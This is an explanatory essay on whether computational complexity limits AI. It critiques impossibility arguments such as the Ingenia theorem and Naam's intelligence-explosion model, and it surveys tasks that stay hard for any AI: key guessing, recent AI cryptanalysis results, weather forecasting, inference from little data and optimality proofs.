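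The experiment tested only whether a model can carry out a plan, since every prompt included the strategy. It also depended on errors being rare and scattered. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) found that errors in Checker Jumping don't fit this pattern. Most moves were easy, but GPT-5.2 and o4-mini got a few of them wrong more than half the time. Voting then makes errors on those moves more likely. If the right answer comes up 40% of the time and one wrong answer comes up 60%, the right one wins a lead-of-three vote only 23% of the time.

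Their method asks the model for the next move several times and accepts the answer if all agree. Otherwise, the model plans eight moves ahead from the current position and from the one before it, and the system chooses the next move by a vote among these plans. Planning ahead can reveal that a move leads to a dead end. With this method, o4-mini could solve the puzzle with 13 pieces of each colour, which takes 195 moves, while single-move calls failed beyond 11 pieces, or 143 moves. Different models also had trouble with different moves, so using several models might help further. But 195 moves is still far fewer than a million, and people who divide a task into steps can't always know in advance which steps a model will get wrong.

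### Memory and the price of each step

A model working alone has only its context window as working memory. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) lists windows of 400,000 tokens for GPT-5 Pro and 1,048,576 for Gemini 3 Pro Preview. If each token is one of about 130,000 possibilities, it carries about 17 bits, so the larger window holds about 18 million bits, or just over two megabytes. Gaussian elimination for parity learning with a hidden string of 5,000 bits needs about 25 million bits, so it would not fit.

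The model also can't erase what it has written. If it writes ten tokens for each swap of the cups, about 100,000 swaps fill the larger window, although only the latest order matters. Starting a new call with just that order fixes this, as MAKER does with the disks. This works when the useful part of the record is short and somebody knows which part it is. Otherwise, the system needs files or a database, and the model has to find the right entry at each step.

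Each added step also requires another full pass through the model. The 20-disk solution is about ten million tokens long. Memory bandwidth limits the 1.6-trillion-parameter model on 20 H100 chips to 42 tokens a second for one user, so writing the solution would take nearly three days, with about 32 trillion operations per move. A laptop running a short program could list the same moves in about a second. MAKER's small model is far cheaper per token, but voting requires at least three calls for every move.

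The gap matters more for longer jobs. Merrill and Sabharwal warn that running a large transformer for a polynomial number of passes probably takes too much computing to be practical. An n³ method for 10,000 items takes a trillion steps. At one token per step and 42 tokens a second, a model would need about 750 years to write them out, while an ordinary processor doing a billion steps a second would need 17 minutes. When a model can state an exact method, it should therefore usually write a program and run it, and generate tokens only for the steps that nobody knows how to program.

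## Do complexity results show that superhuman AI is impossible?

No known theorem in complexity theory rules out superhuman AI. Sikka and Sikka's attempt failed because a limit on one pass through a model doesn't limit a system that makes many passes. Other critics have looked for barriers that don't depend on how a particular model works. They argue that learning to behave like a person takes too long, that designing a better AI would be too hard for an AI, or that physics doesn't allow enough computation.

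### Is it intractable to learn human behaviour?

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) make the boldest claim, in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They accept that thinking may be a form of computation, but say they have proved that engineers can't recreate it by machine learning in any realistic time.

They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. Ingenia's data contain no errors, and Ingenia may use any learning method, including those nobody has invented yet. They call the task *AI-by-Learning*:

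- Ingenia receives a number K and can draw examples from a distribution D. Each example pairs a situation s, described in n bits, with a behaviour b that a person might show in it.
- Ingenia must find a program of length at most K that picks a fitting behaviour slightly more often than chance. If there are |B| possible behaviours and |Bₛ| of them fit, the program must succeed with probability at least |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n).
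- Ingenia has to find such a program only with probability δ(n). Both δ(n) and ε(n) can be small, as long as they shrink no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n.

If five of 100 behaviours fit, a random choice succeeds 5% of the time. With situations of 1,000 bits and ε(n) = 1/n, ε is 0.1%, so a program that succeeds 5.1% of the time is good enough.

Their *Ingenia Theorem* states that even this task is intractable, by which they mean NP-hard. The proof uses an artificial problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, in which each example is a string of bits with a label, 0 or 1. Either some short, fast program predicts every label, or no program of that length does noticeably better than guessing. Shuichi Hirahara had shown in 2022 that it is NP-hard to tell which. The proof then takes four steps:

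1. Suppose that a fast method solves AI-by-Learning.
2. Give it examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, treating the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours.
3. Run the method several times, test each program it produces on new examples, and keep the best one.
4. If the best program clearly beats guessing, a perfect program exists. Otherwise, none does. The fast method has therefore solved an NP-hard problem.

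Even if the proof is sound, this limit is conjectured, because nobody has proved that NP-hard problems have no fast methods. Van Rooij and colleagues nevertheless concluded that any AI built in the next few decades will be a "decoy", which seems human-like in casual tests but behaves wrongly in exponentially many situations. They add that building abilities separately and combining them can't help, since that would be another fast method for the whole task.

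Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, objects that D stands for two different things. In the task description, D is the distribution of human behaviour, but in step 2 of the proof it can be any distribution from which a fast program can draw examples. A method might learn well from human behaviour but fail on Hirahara's artificial strings, and the proof wouldn't apply to it. If D can be anything, the theorem shows only that no fast method learns every pattern a fast program can produce. Computer scientists have known roughly this since the 1980s. For example, a cryptographic hash function scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody knows how to learn the rule from examples.

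The proof uses no facts about people, so it would work equally well for other subjects. Guerzhoy replaces human behaviour with the correct labels for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The same reasoning then "proves" that no practical method can learn to label the photographs, although neural networks have done so since 2012. It also "proves" that no practical method can learn to identify pictures with an average brightness above 128 on a scale from 0 to 255, a test any programmer could write in a line or two.

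A worst-case result doesn't show that a particular case is hard. Satisfiability is NP-hard, but formulas with only two alternatives in each condition are always easy to solve. Van Rooij and colleagues argued that Ingenia's ideal conditions make their result a lower bound on the difficulty of the real task. Error-free data do make the task easier, but having to cope with every possible D makes it harder. The result therefore isn't a lower bound on the difficulty of learning from people.

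Guerzhoy writes that van Rooij and her co-authors consider it significant that the proof uses only distributions that a fast program can sample. That restriction doesn't help much, because a fast program can also produce gibberish that no person would write. A repaired proof would need a mathematical description of human behaviour, which nobody has.

One could try to repair the argument by pointing out that people can carry out algorithms with pencil and paper, so human behaviour may include patterns that no method can learn. For example, nobody could predict the messages of someone who scrambles them with a secret random key. But other people can't predict them either, so an AI that failed to do so would be no less human-like. If the training examples include the person's written working, the pattern may even be easy to learn.

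A repaired proof would also have to account for *inductive bias*, the assumptions that make a learning method favour some patterns over others. Averaged over all possible problems, no method is better than another, but for any particular problem a good one exists. Convolutional networks suit photographs, and children seem to be born with brains suited to learning from other people.

No single fixed distribution can be intractable in the sense the theorem uses. Van Rooij and colleagues accept that some program produces human behaviour. A "learning method" that printed that program without using its data would solve the human version of the task immediately. Nobody knows how to write that method, but the difficulty of discovering a method doesn't count towards its complexity, which is based on how long it takes to run.

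Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have shown that learning human behaviour is feasible. Van Rooij and colleagues wrote that anyone who finds an AI very human-like isn't testing it critically enough, so it's hard to say what experience with AI systems would count as evidence against them. In any case, their theorem is about imitating people, and an AI can surpass people without imitating them, as AlphaZero did at chess.

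### Would each AI design a weaker successor?

The technologist Ramez Naam argued against an *intelligence explosion*, in which an AI designs a better AI, which designs an even better one, and so on until AIs are far more intelligent than people. *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes his argument at length. He pointed out that even the fastest and least accurate methods for simulating molecules take about n² steps for a molecule of size n. If designing intelligence is similar, he wrote, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself.

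To get this figure, suppose that a mind of capability c does c units of design work in a fixed period, and that designing a mind of capability n takes n² units. A mind of capability 2 does two units of work, which is enough to design a successor of capability √2, or about 1.41, which is 71% of 2.

But the team had a capability of only 1. Designing a mind of capability 2 takes four units of work, so the team must have had four periods. If the AI also gets four periods, it does eight units of work and designs a successor of capability √8, or 2.83, which is 41% better than itself.

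In a later post, Naam did assume that a mind of capability 1 can create one of capability 2. His reader Paul Baumbart plotted what would happen next, and capability levelled off in nearly every version where difficulty rose faster than capability. The table shows the n² case under three assumptions. In the last column, each designer adds to its predecessors' work instead of starting again.

| Capability | A quarter of the team's time | The team's time, starting again | The team's time, building on earlier work |
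|---|---|---|---|
| First AI | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 1.41 | 2.83 | 3.46 |
| Third | 1.19 | 3.36 | 5.09 |
| Fourth | 1.09 | 3.67 | 6.80 |
| In the long run | 1 | 4 | rises by about 2 each time |

The difficulty is n² in every column, yet capability falls in one, levels off in another and keeps rising in the third. None shows an explosion, which supports Naam's main point. But he was arguing about speed, and an AI that levelled off at 4 would still be four times as capable as the whole team that built the first AI. If each added unit of capability doubled the work, progress would slow sharply even in the third column. If more capable AIs could also obtain more chips, progress would be faster. Naam acknowledged that Baumbart's curves leave out new hardware that arrives over time. The model also needs a scale on which one mind is exactly twice as capable as another, and nobody has one.

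In a September 2026 essay, *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?*, Naam relied on measured feedback instead of an assumed exponent. He read AI results on OpenAI's real research tasks as flat, as one would expect if AI were doing little to speed up its own development. The Epoch Capabilities Index has recently risen faster, but this is only weak evidence against him because it rests on three models, and larger budgets or better chips could explain it. AlphaEvolve provides a small example of feedback, having cut Gemini's training time by 1%. Such measurements can test whether an explosion has begun, but not whether one is possible.

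### From hard problems to weak AI

Naam also cited the travelling salesman problem and protein folding to show how quickly useful problems become hard. Gwern set out the steps that would lead from such examples to the conclusion that AI won't change much:

1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent faces are NP-hard or similarly difficult.
2. Such tasks can be solved only at small sizes.
3. The best agent can therefore solve only slightly larger instances than other agents can.
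4. Solving a slightly larger instance brings only a slightly greater reward.
5. Slightly greater rewards make little difference in the long run.
6. So an AI that becomes the best agent will make little difference in the long run.
7. If each AI makes little difference, all of them together do too.
8. So AI will make little difference overall.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, but Gwern considers each of the first five false or questionable. The first two are about worst cases, but a program can be useful without solving those. William Cook and his colleagues found the shortest tour of 81,998 bars, and AlphaFold predicts protein shapes without solving the general folding problem. The Computational Complexity blog post *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026) observes that AI and other advances have brought most of the good consequences people expected from P = NP, while ciphers remain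 unbroken. An AI can also take on tasks that people would hardly attempt. The neural network PlaNet, for example, estimates where a photograph was taken.

The third premise is true of brute-force search, where even a much faster machine helps little, but not of methods that take n² steps. Growth rates leave out constant factors, so two agents that face the same growth rate can still differ greatly in speed. Gwern points out that in Naam's model the AI has a fixed amount of computing power, while a capable AI might get more.

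Aaronson, quoted in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, argues more generally that if P ≠ NP, brains are limited as well as computers, so we can't infer from it which will do better. To surpass people, a machine only needs better rules of thumb than the imperfect ones evolution gave us, not a fast way to solve every NP problem.

Mathematics that is hard for computers will be hard for people too. Nathan Myhrvold, formerly Microsoft's chief technology officer, overlooked this when he argued that people who work on computationally hard problems needn't fear for their jobs, at least for now, because some mathematics will always be difficult for computers. If their proofs of Valiant's conjecture hold up, AI systems have proved something that people had tried to prove for 47 years.

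Gwern disputes the fourth premise with examples in which a small advantage brings a large reward. A runner can win a race by a fraction of a second. A delivery company's profit may be only a few per cent of its revenue, so routes that cut costs by 1 or 2 per cent can give it a major advantage over its rivals.

Small advantages can also multiply, contrary to the fifth premise. Suppose a research project has ten stages that must all succeed. A team that succeeds at each stage 80% of the time completes 11% of its projects, while a team that succeeds 95% of the time completes 60%. Similarly, a player who wins 94% of games against an opponent will win about 99.8% of best-of-five matches.

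Gwern also compares the number of neurons (nerve cells) in different animals. A fly has about 250,000, a mouse 71 million, a cat 760 million and a person 86 billion. A mouse hardly seems 284 times as clever as a fly, so each extra neuron appears to add less than the one before. Yet the difference between people and other animals was enough for people to take over most of the planet. The comparison is only suggestive, because nobody can measure intelligence across species and elephants have three times as many neurons as people. But it shows that diminishing returns are compatible with very large effects.

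The seventh step is doubtful too, because software is easy to copy. A person needs years to become strong at Go, but a Go program can run on another computer as soon as somebody copies it. Millions of AIs that were each no better than a good engineer could still transform engineering.

These replies refute the claim that hard problems must keep AI weak, but they don't show that AI will become strong, since a small advantage sometimes stays small. Gwern concludes that complexity classes are too general to be much use in judging what people or AIs can achieve.

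### Do physical bounds leave too little room?

Grabowska and Gunia (2024), in *On quantum computing for artificial superintelligence*, argued from physics as well as complexity theory. Their main argument, published in a philosophy-of-science journal, runs roughly as follows:

1. People have long expected superintelligence to come from growth in computing power.
2. Some hope that quantum computers will go beyond the limits of ordinary machines.
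3. Physics prevents this. Bekenstein's bound and Bremermann's limit exclude the infinite memory and speed that a machine would need to solve undecidable problems. Measuring n qubits yields at most n bits, and quantum computers probably can't solve NP-complete problems in polynomial time.
4. An intelligence explosion driven by quantum computers seems to require solving both kinds of problem.
5. So quantum computers won't cause one.

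The third step is mostly right, but the fourth is weak. No person can solve the halting problem or quickly solve every NP-complete problem, so an AI could far surpass people without doing either.

They conclude only that quantum technology alone won't produce superintelligence, not that superintelligence is impossible. That is reasonable, since large quantum speedups are known only for special problems. They also note that an AI that learns by trial and error depends on how many times it can interact with its surroundings, which a faster processor doesn't change.

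The table suggests that the physical bounds don't support a stronger conclusion about AI in general. The operations aren't all of the same kind, but the gaps are so large that this hardly matters.

| System | Operations a second |
|---|---|
| Human brain, Carlsmith's central estimate | 10¹⁵ |
| 100-megawatt site of Rubin chips, 8-bit | 7 × 10²⁰ |
| One kilogram of ordinary matter, Lloyd's estimate | 10⁴⁰ |
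| One kilogram at Bremermann's limit | about 10⁵⁰ |

A machine could do a billion times as much computing as a brain and still be 26 orders of magnitude below Bremermann's limit for one kilogram. A limit that high can't show that intelligence must stop near the human level. By Carlsmith's estimate, the Rubin site already does as much arithmetic as 700,000 brains, so any shortfall in its abilities isn't due to a lack of arithmetic. Dettmers looked for a barrier much closer to present machines, but he found engineering limits.

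### What do brains prove?

A human brain consists of ordinary matter and runs on about 20 watts, so no law of physics prevents a system of that size and power from having human-level intelligence. The brain would be a counterexample to any claimed proof that such intelligence takes an astronomical amount of computing on any physical device.

The conclusion that a computer could do the same also assumes that computers can match whatever the brain does. Penrose and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff reject this assumption, holding that consciousness depends on quantum processes inside neurons that no program can reproduce. Grabowska and Gunia find little evidence for their view. Critics calculate that such delicate quantum states wouldn't last long enough to matter in a warm, wet brain. People are also poor at factoring large numbers, one of the few tasks known to suit quantum computers.

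In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) argue that AGI is mathematically impossible because minds and their surroundings are complex systems that no model can capture well enough. They also dispute the principle that a computer can simulate any physical process, and argue that AI's rising test scores are unreliable, partly because test material leaks into the training data.

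The criticism of test scores is fair, but it doesn't apply to wins at chess or proofs that Lean has checked. The main argument would also have to show that AI needs an accurate model of the mind or the world. People deal with the same unpredictable world using only rough models, and a chess program can win without modeling its opponent's brain.

If a computer can match one capable person, the step to superhuman performance looks much smaller. Electronic signals travel far faster than nerve signals, and a computer's owner can add memory or copy the program. If they divided the work well, a thousand copies that each worked ten times as fast as a person would do 10,000 person-years of work in a year. They wouldn't need to solve any problem that is beyond people in principle.

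Brains don't show how hard it is to find such a design. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years and vast numbers of animals to get from the first nervous systems to people. It may also have succeeded by luck. Observers like us exist only where evolution succeeded, so we can't infer much from our existence about how likely success was. Van Rooij and colleagues could therefore be right that engineers won't find the design soon, even given everything brains prove. But their theorem doesn't establish that, because it isn't about human behaviour in particular.

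Human brains also provide little evidence about how far above the human level more intelligence would remain useful. Human abilities may not be near a maximum, since evolution had to build a brain that a body could feed and a mother could give birth to. But the gains from being cleverer depend on the task. A careful child can play noughts and crosses perfectly, so no AI can do better. Chess programs kept improving long after they had beaten the world champion. Nobody knows what perfect performance would look like in scientific research or running a company, or how far people are from it.

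## What would stay out of reach of even the most capable AI?

No known theorem keeps AI at or below the human level, but some tasks would stay out of reach however intelligent an AI became. Some need more computation than any machine could supply, and others need facts that the machine doesn't have. For example, an AI that can't see behind a closed door will be no better than a child at guessing how a fair coin landed there. These limits affect codebreaking, weather forecasting, physics and chess in different ways.

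### Guessing a key

A 256-bit key from a good random process is like a record of 256 coin tosses. All 1.2 × 10⁷⁷ possible keys are equally likely, so there is no pattern to learn and no best place to start. Anyone who tries 10³⁰ of them has a chance of about 10⁻⁴⁷ of finding the right one, however cleverly they choose the order. Intelligence helps only if the key isn't really random. For example, a password from a list of the ten million most common ones takes at most ten million tries to find, about as many as a 23-bit key.

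An attacker can also look for a weakness in the cipher. Hand-made ciphers often leave patterns, and in 2026 an engineer used GPT-6 Astra to read a coded military letter from 1809 in six hours, according to TechRadar's *'What AI mostly brings is persistence'*. A *one-time pad* leaves no patterns because its key is random, as long as the message, and never reused. Five scrambled letters could stand for "HELLO", "LATER" or any other five letters, depending on the key, and nothing in the scrambled text makes one more likely than another. This limit is mathematical, as Claude Shannon proved in the 1940s that no amount of computing can break such a cipher.

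AES gives weaker protection because people use its short keys to encrypt long messages. A few known blocks of text are enough to determine the key, so the attacker lacks only a fast way to work it out. Cryptographers conjecture that no fast way exists but haven't proved it, so an AI might find a weakness that people have missed.

People have missed cryptographic weaknesses before. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) cites SIKE, a candidate for the US government's post-quantum standards, which are meant to resist quantum computers. Researchers eventually found a way to break it completely in an hour on a laptop.

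### What AI had found by the end of 2026

In July 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found new attacks on several schemes that experts had studied for years. The table compares them with the best earlier attacks.

| Target | Best earlier attack | Claude's attack | Version in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256, a small version of a signature scheme | 2⁶⁴ steps | 2³⁸ steps | none |
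| AES-128 cut to 7 rounds | 200 to 800 times slower | about 2⁸⁹ steps | 10 rounds |
| LEA, a cipher for low-power devices, cut to 13 rounds | 2⁸⁶ steps | under an hour on a desktop computer | 24 rounds |

HAWK, the most important, was a candidate for a post-quantum standard and had survived two rounds of expert review. Its security depends on a problem about *lattices*, regular grids of points in many dimensions. Mathematicians had proved that a certain kind of hidden symmetry in a lattice would help an attacker, but didn't know whether anyone could find one in HAWK's lattice. Claude found one in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. One copy of the model had rejected the idea as infeasible before another made it work.

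The attack still takes exponential time, so doubling the key size would restore the security. But according to Wetmore (2026), in *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK*, the scheme's main attraction was its efficiency, and its designers withdrew it. The cryptographer Matthew Green (2026), in *some notes about anthropics new results*, was most concerned that the attack needed no new mathematics. It applied known tools more thoroughly than people had, and other schemes may have similar flaws.

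The AES result is much less alarming. The attacker would first have to get 2¹⁰⁵ chosen blocks encrypted under the secret key, which would fill about 6 × 10³² bytes. Green calls the result a small step beyond work from 2013. Claude found the method in a week, but two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. In tests for *CryptanalysisBench* (2026), a set of 191 codebreaking tasks, other models found a new attack on a cipher called SpoC and an error in the published security proof of another scheme, KINDI.

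In late November, rumours spread that an AI company had broken 2,048-bit RSA. Metz writes in *AI has not cracked encryption yet, but it is getting closer* that no practical break of RSA had been found. On 30 November, Anthropic instead published a quantum attack on the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two of the standards now replacing RSA. An independent panel of cryptographers assessed the attack in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026).

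The number of operations the attack needs grows roughly as n to the power log n, where n measures the size of each component of the lattice. If n doubles from 256 to 512, 2ⁿ rises from 2²⁵⁶ to 2⁵¹², while n^(log₂ n) rises only from 2⁶⁴ to 2⁸¹. The real attack has a much larger exponent, and CIRG estimates that breaking even the smallest versions of the standards with this attack would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. Older attacks are much faster, though still far from practical. The standards also keep n at 256 and gain strength by adding components, so the slower growth doesn't directly weaken them.

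The refutations of the exponential time hypothesis in October were similarly far from practical use. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, estimates that methods like Anthropic's can't gain anything on general 3-SAT formulas with fewer than about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, show that theorists can derive weaker forms of many of their lower bounds from an older hypothesis that has not been refuted.

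Such results can still be early warnings. CIRG expects researchers to improve the lattice attack soon, but doesn't know whether the improvements will matter at real key sizes. The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) quotes Anthropic as calling the attack "a limited signal" that more weaknesses could be found in lattices of this type. In NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026), Aaronson describes "a period of enormous volatility for cryptography".

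Green expects ciphers such as AES to hold up better than public-key schemes. A cipher's designers can make it as messy as they like, but public-key schemes depend on a handful of mathematical structures that few people have studied closely. CIRG recommends continuing the move to the new standards and combining schemes that use different mathematics. The US standards agency has already chosen a backup that doesn't use lattices, according to Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*.

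An AI that could never guess a 256-bit key might still read messages protected by that key, because most attackers don't need to break the cipher. *Complexity no Bar to AI* lists ways in which the US National Security Agency has got round encryption, including stolen keys, tampered hardware and faulty software, and concludes that the difficulty of the mathematics is often among the least important factors in a system's security. Mythos Preview had found programming errors in several major encryption libraries before it attacked any algorithms.

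### Forecasting the weather

In 1961 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz restarted a simple computer simulation of the weather from a printout that rounded 0.506127 to 0.506. The new run soon looked nothing like the old one. Systems in which tiny differences grow this quickly are called *chaotic*, and forecasting them takes very precise starting data.

Suppose errors in a temperature forecast double every two days, and the forecast is useless once they reach 8°C. Errors double five times in ten days, so a ten-day forecast can start with an error of at most 0.25°C. A 12-day forecast adds another doubling, which lowers the limit to 0.125°C. Each extra two days requires data that is twice as accurate throughout the atmosphere.

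| Length of forecast | Largest starting error |
|---|---|
| 10 days | 0.25°C |
| 20 days | 0.008°C |
| 40 days | 0.000008°C |
| 80 days | 0.000000000007°C |

Under this rule, a forecaster with enough data could predict the weather any distance ahead. Lorenz argued in 1969 that the real atmosphere is harder to predict, because errors in small features such as single clouds grow faster than errors in large ones such as storms. Measuring smaller features therefore extends the forecast by less and less. A standard theory of turbulence implies that each time forecasters halve the size of the smallest features they measure, they gain 63% as much time as they did from the previous halving. If the first halving adds five days, the next ones add 3.1 days, 2 days and so on, and the total never exceeds about 13.5 days. The five days are invented, but Lorenz's own estimate of the limit was similar, at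 a little over two weeks.

In 2019 Fuqing Zhang and colleagues used two of the best weather models to test how far ahead weather can be predicted, and again found a limit of about two weeks for day-to-day weather outside the tropics. Making the starting data ten times as accurate as today's extended the forecasts by at most five days. If errors doubled every two days, the gain would have been 6.6 days.

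Machine learning has improved forecasts within this limit. Google DeepMind's GraphCast, trained on decades of weather data, makes a ten-day forecast in under a minute. In 2023 it beat the leading conventional model on most measures. In 2025 Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim used it to challenge the limit. They adjusted the starting data for forecasts throughout 2020 until GraphCast's predictions fitted the weather that followed. The average error at ten days fell by 86%, and the forecasts remained better than chance beyond 30 days.

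However, they found the adjustments by using the later weather, which a real forecaster doesn't have. Some of the adjustments also seem to have compensated for GraphCast's own faults, because the adjusted data reduced the errors of another AI model, Pangu-Weather, by only 21% at best. AI models may also make the atmosphere look more predictable than it is, because Tobias Selz and George Craig showed in 2023 that very small errors grow too slowly in Pangu-Weather.

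The two-week limit is therefore an estimate, and a more capable AI might show that it is too low. The atmosphere's sensitivity to small differences is a physical limit, while the gaps in today's measurements are an engineering one. A more capable AI can make better use of each measurement and choose better places for the instruments, but it can't replace the measurements. It can also predict averages more than two weeks ahead. Nobody can forecast whether it will rain in Paris on a particular day next July, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January.

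### Physics from three frames of video

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of advanced AI since the early 2000s, famously claimed that a superintelligence would need very little data. In his 2008 essay *That Alien Message*, he wrote that one watching a falling apple through a webcam would have thought of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis.

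He reasons that people waste most of the evidence they see. A modest webcam image contains about seven million bits, and each bit could in principle rule out half of the remaining theories. His point about waste is fair, and the attack on HAWK is a small example of what people can overlook in material they already have.

But a bit rules out a theory only if the theory predicts it wrongly. By Bayes' rule, the odds between two theories after seeing some data are the odds beforehand multiplied by the ratio of the probabilities the two theories gave the data. If both theories predict the frames equally well, that ratio is 1 and the odds don't change, however many bits the frames contain.

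At 30 frames a second, the falling apple drops about 1.1 centimetres further between the second and third frames than between the first and second. Near the Earth, general relativity changes Newton's prediction by roughly one part in a billion, which alters that 1.1 centimetres by about 10⁻¹¹ metres, a tenth of the width of an atom. If one pixel covers a millimetre, the frames can't show a change that small. Three heights can't even show that the acceleration is constant, because some constant acceleration fits any three heights exactly.

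The AI could still prefer the simpler theory. Yudkowsky's argument relies heavily on this, and simplicity has often been a good guide in physics. But for these frames, Newton's theory is simpler. Also, no program can perfectly rank all theories by simplicity, since that would solve the halting problem.

This kind of reasoning has both succeeded and failed in astronomy. In 1846 Urbain Le Verrier worked out from irregularities in Uranus's orbit that there must be another planet, and observers found Neptune within a degree of where he predicted. In 1859 he explained an irregularity in Mercury's orbit the same way, but the planet he proposed didn't exist. General relativity, which Einstein published in 1915, explained the irregularity. A much cleverer astronomer might have thought of the theory in 1859, but would still have needed new observations to rule out every kind of unseen matter near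 the Sun.

Even the most capable AI would have to wait for new observations. Suppose a drug lowers the yearly risk of death from 2% to 1.8%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this by the usual statistical standard, a one-year trial needs about 73,000 people in each group. An AI could reduce that number by choosing patients at higher risk, or save time by finding a blood test that shows the effect early. But somebody would have to check that the blood test predicts survival, which means waiting to see who survives. A simulation can sometimes replace an experiment when scientists already know the relevant laws, but not when the experiment is meant to discover them.

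### The best answer and a good one

Proving that an answer is the best possible can be far harder than finding an excellent one. Storing the right move for each of the roughly 10⁴⁴ chess positions, with one silicon atom per position, would take silicon weighing about as much as the Earth's atmosphere. Proving only the result from the opening position would take a shorter proof. If the work grew in proportion to the number of positions, scaling up the checkers proof to chess would take about 2 × 10³⁷ steps. If it grew only as the square root of that number, because the proof needs just one good reply to each of the opponent's moves, it would take about 5 × 10²⁵ steps. A million computers each doing a billion steps a second would still need more than 1,000 years for that.

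Both extrapolations are crude, and an AI might find general arguments that settle huge numbers of positions at once. The limit for ordinary chess is therefore a matter of engineering. It also makes little difference to anyone who just wants to win, because chess programs already beat every human player without such a proof.

A manager can quickly check a 40-hour factory schedule once someone has found it, but proving that no schedule takes 39 hours requires ruling out all the others. Most theorists believe that some claims of this kind have no short proof, a conjecture slightly stronger than P ≠ NP. If they are right, an AI that found the best schedule immediately might still be unable to prove that it was the best, because there might be no short proof to find.

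A firm rarely needs that proof. *Complexity no Bar to AI* observes that gaining the last fraction of a per cent can take enormous amounts of computing. If a delivery company spends $100 million a year on its routes and a program proves that they cost at most 0.05% more than the best possible, perfect routes would save it at most $50,000. No AI could save more without changing the problem, for example by moving the warehouses. A guarantee matters more when an opponent is looking for a case where the program fails, as KataGo's opponents did.

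### Controlling what can't be predicted

Changing the problem from prediction to control can also help with chaos. *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes the physicist Freeman Dyson's paraphrase of John von Neumann, who hoped computers would let people predict every stable process and control every unstable one. For example, nobody can predict which way a broom balanced on one hand would fall, but small movements of the hand keep it upright.

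Instability even reduces the energy needed for control, because a small push can have a large effect. In the 1980s NASA used little fuel to send an old space probe to a comet, by choosing a path on which small changes of speed, and the Moon's gravity, made a large difference. Engineers could choose the right pushes because they could calculate where each would lead. They can't do this for weather a month ahead. A small push today would change next month's storms, but nobody could tell whether it would make them better or worse.

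A controller that keeps measuring and correcting, as with the broom, does not need a long forecast. But if errors double in a fixed time, it needs at least one bit of new information per doubling for every independent way in which they can grow. Errors can grow in only a few independent ways for a broom, but in an enormous number for the atmosphere. Controlling the atmosphere would also require machines that could push the air wherever a correction was needed.

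Dyson thought von Neumann had been wrong about the weather, because chaotic motion is generally neither predictable nor controllable. That is too pessimistic for simple systems. In 1990 experimenters used small, well-timed changes in a magnetic field to hold a chaotically swaying metal ribbon in a regular rhythm. Dyson's judgement still holds for the weather, but a farmer can protect crops from it with a greenhouse, without having to predict or control it.

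Taking control of a system also affects only what happens afterward. An AI that ran a company's computers could choose the company's next encryption key instead of guessing it. It still couldn't read an old message if the company had used a one-time pad and destroyed the key.
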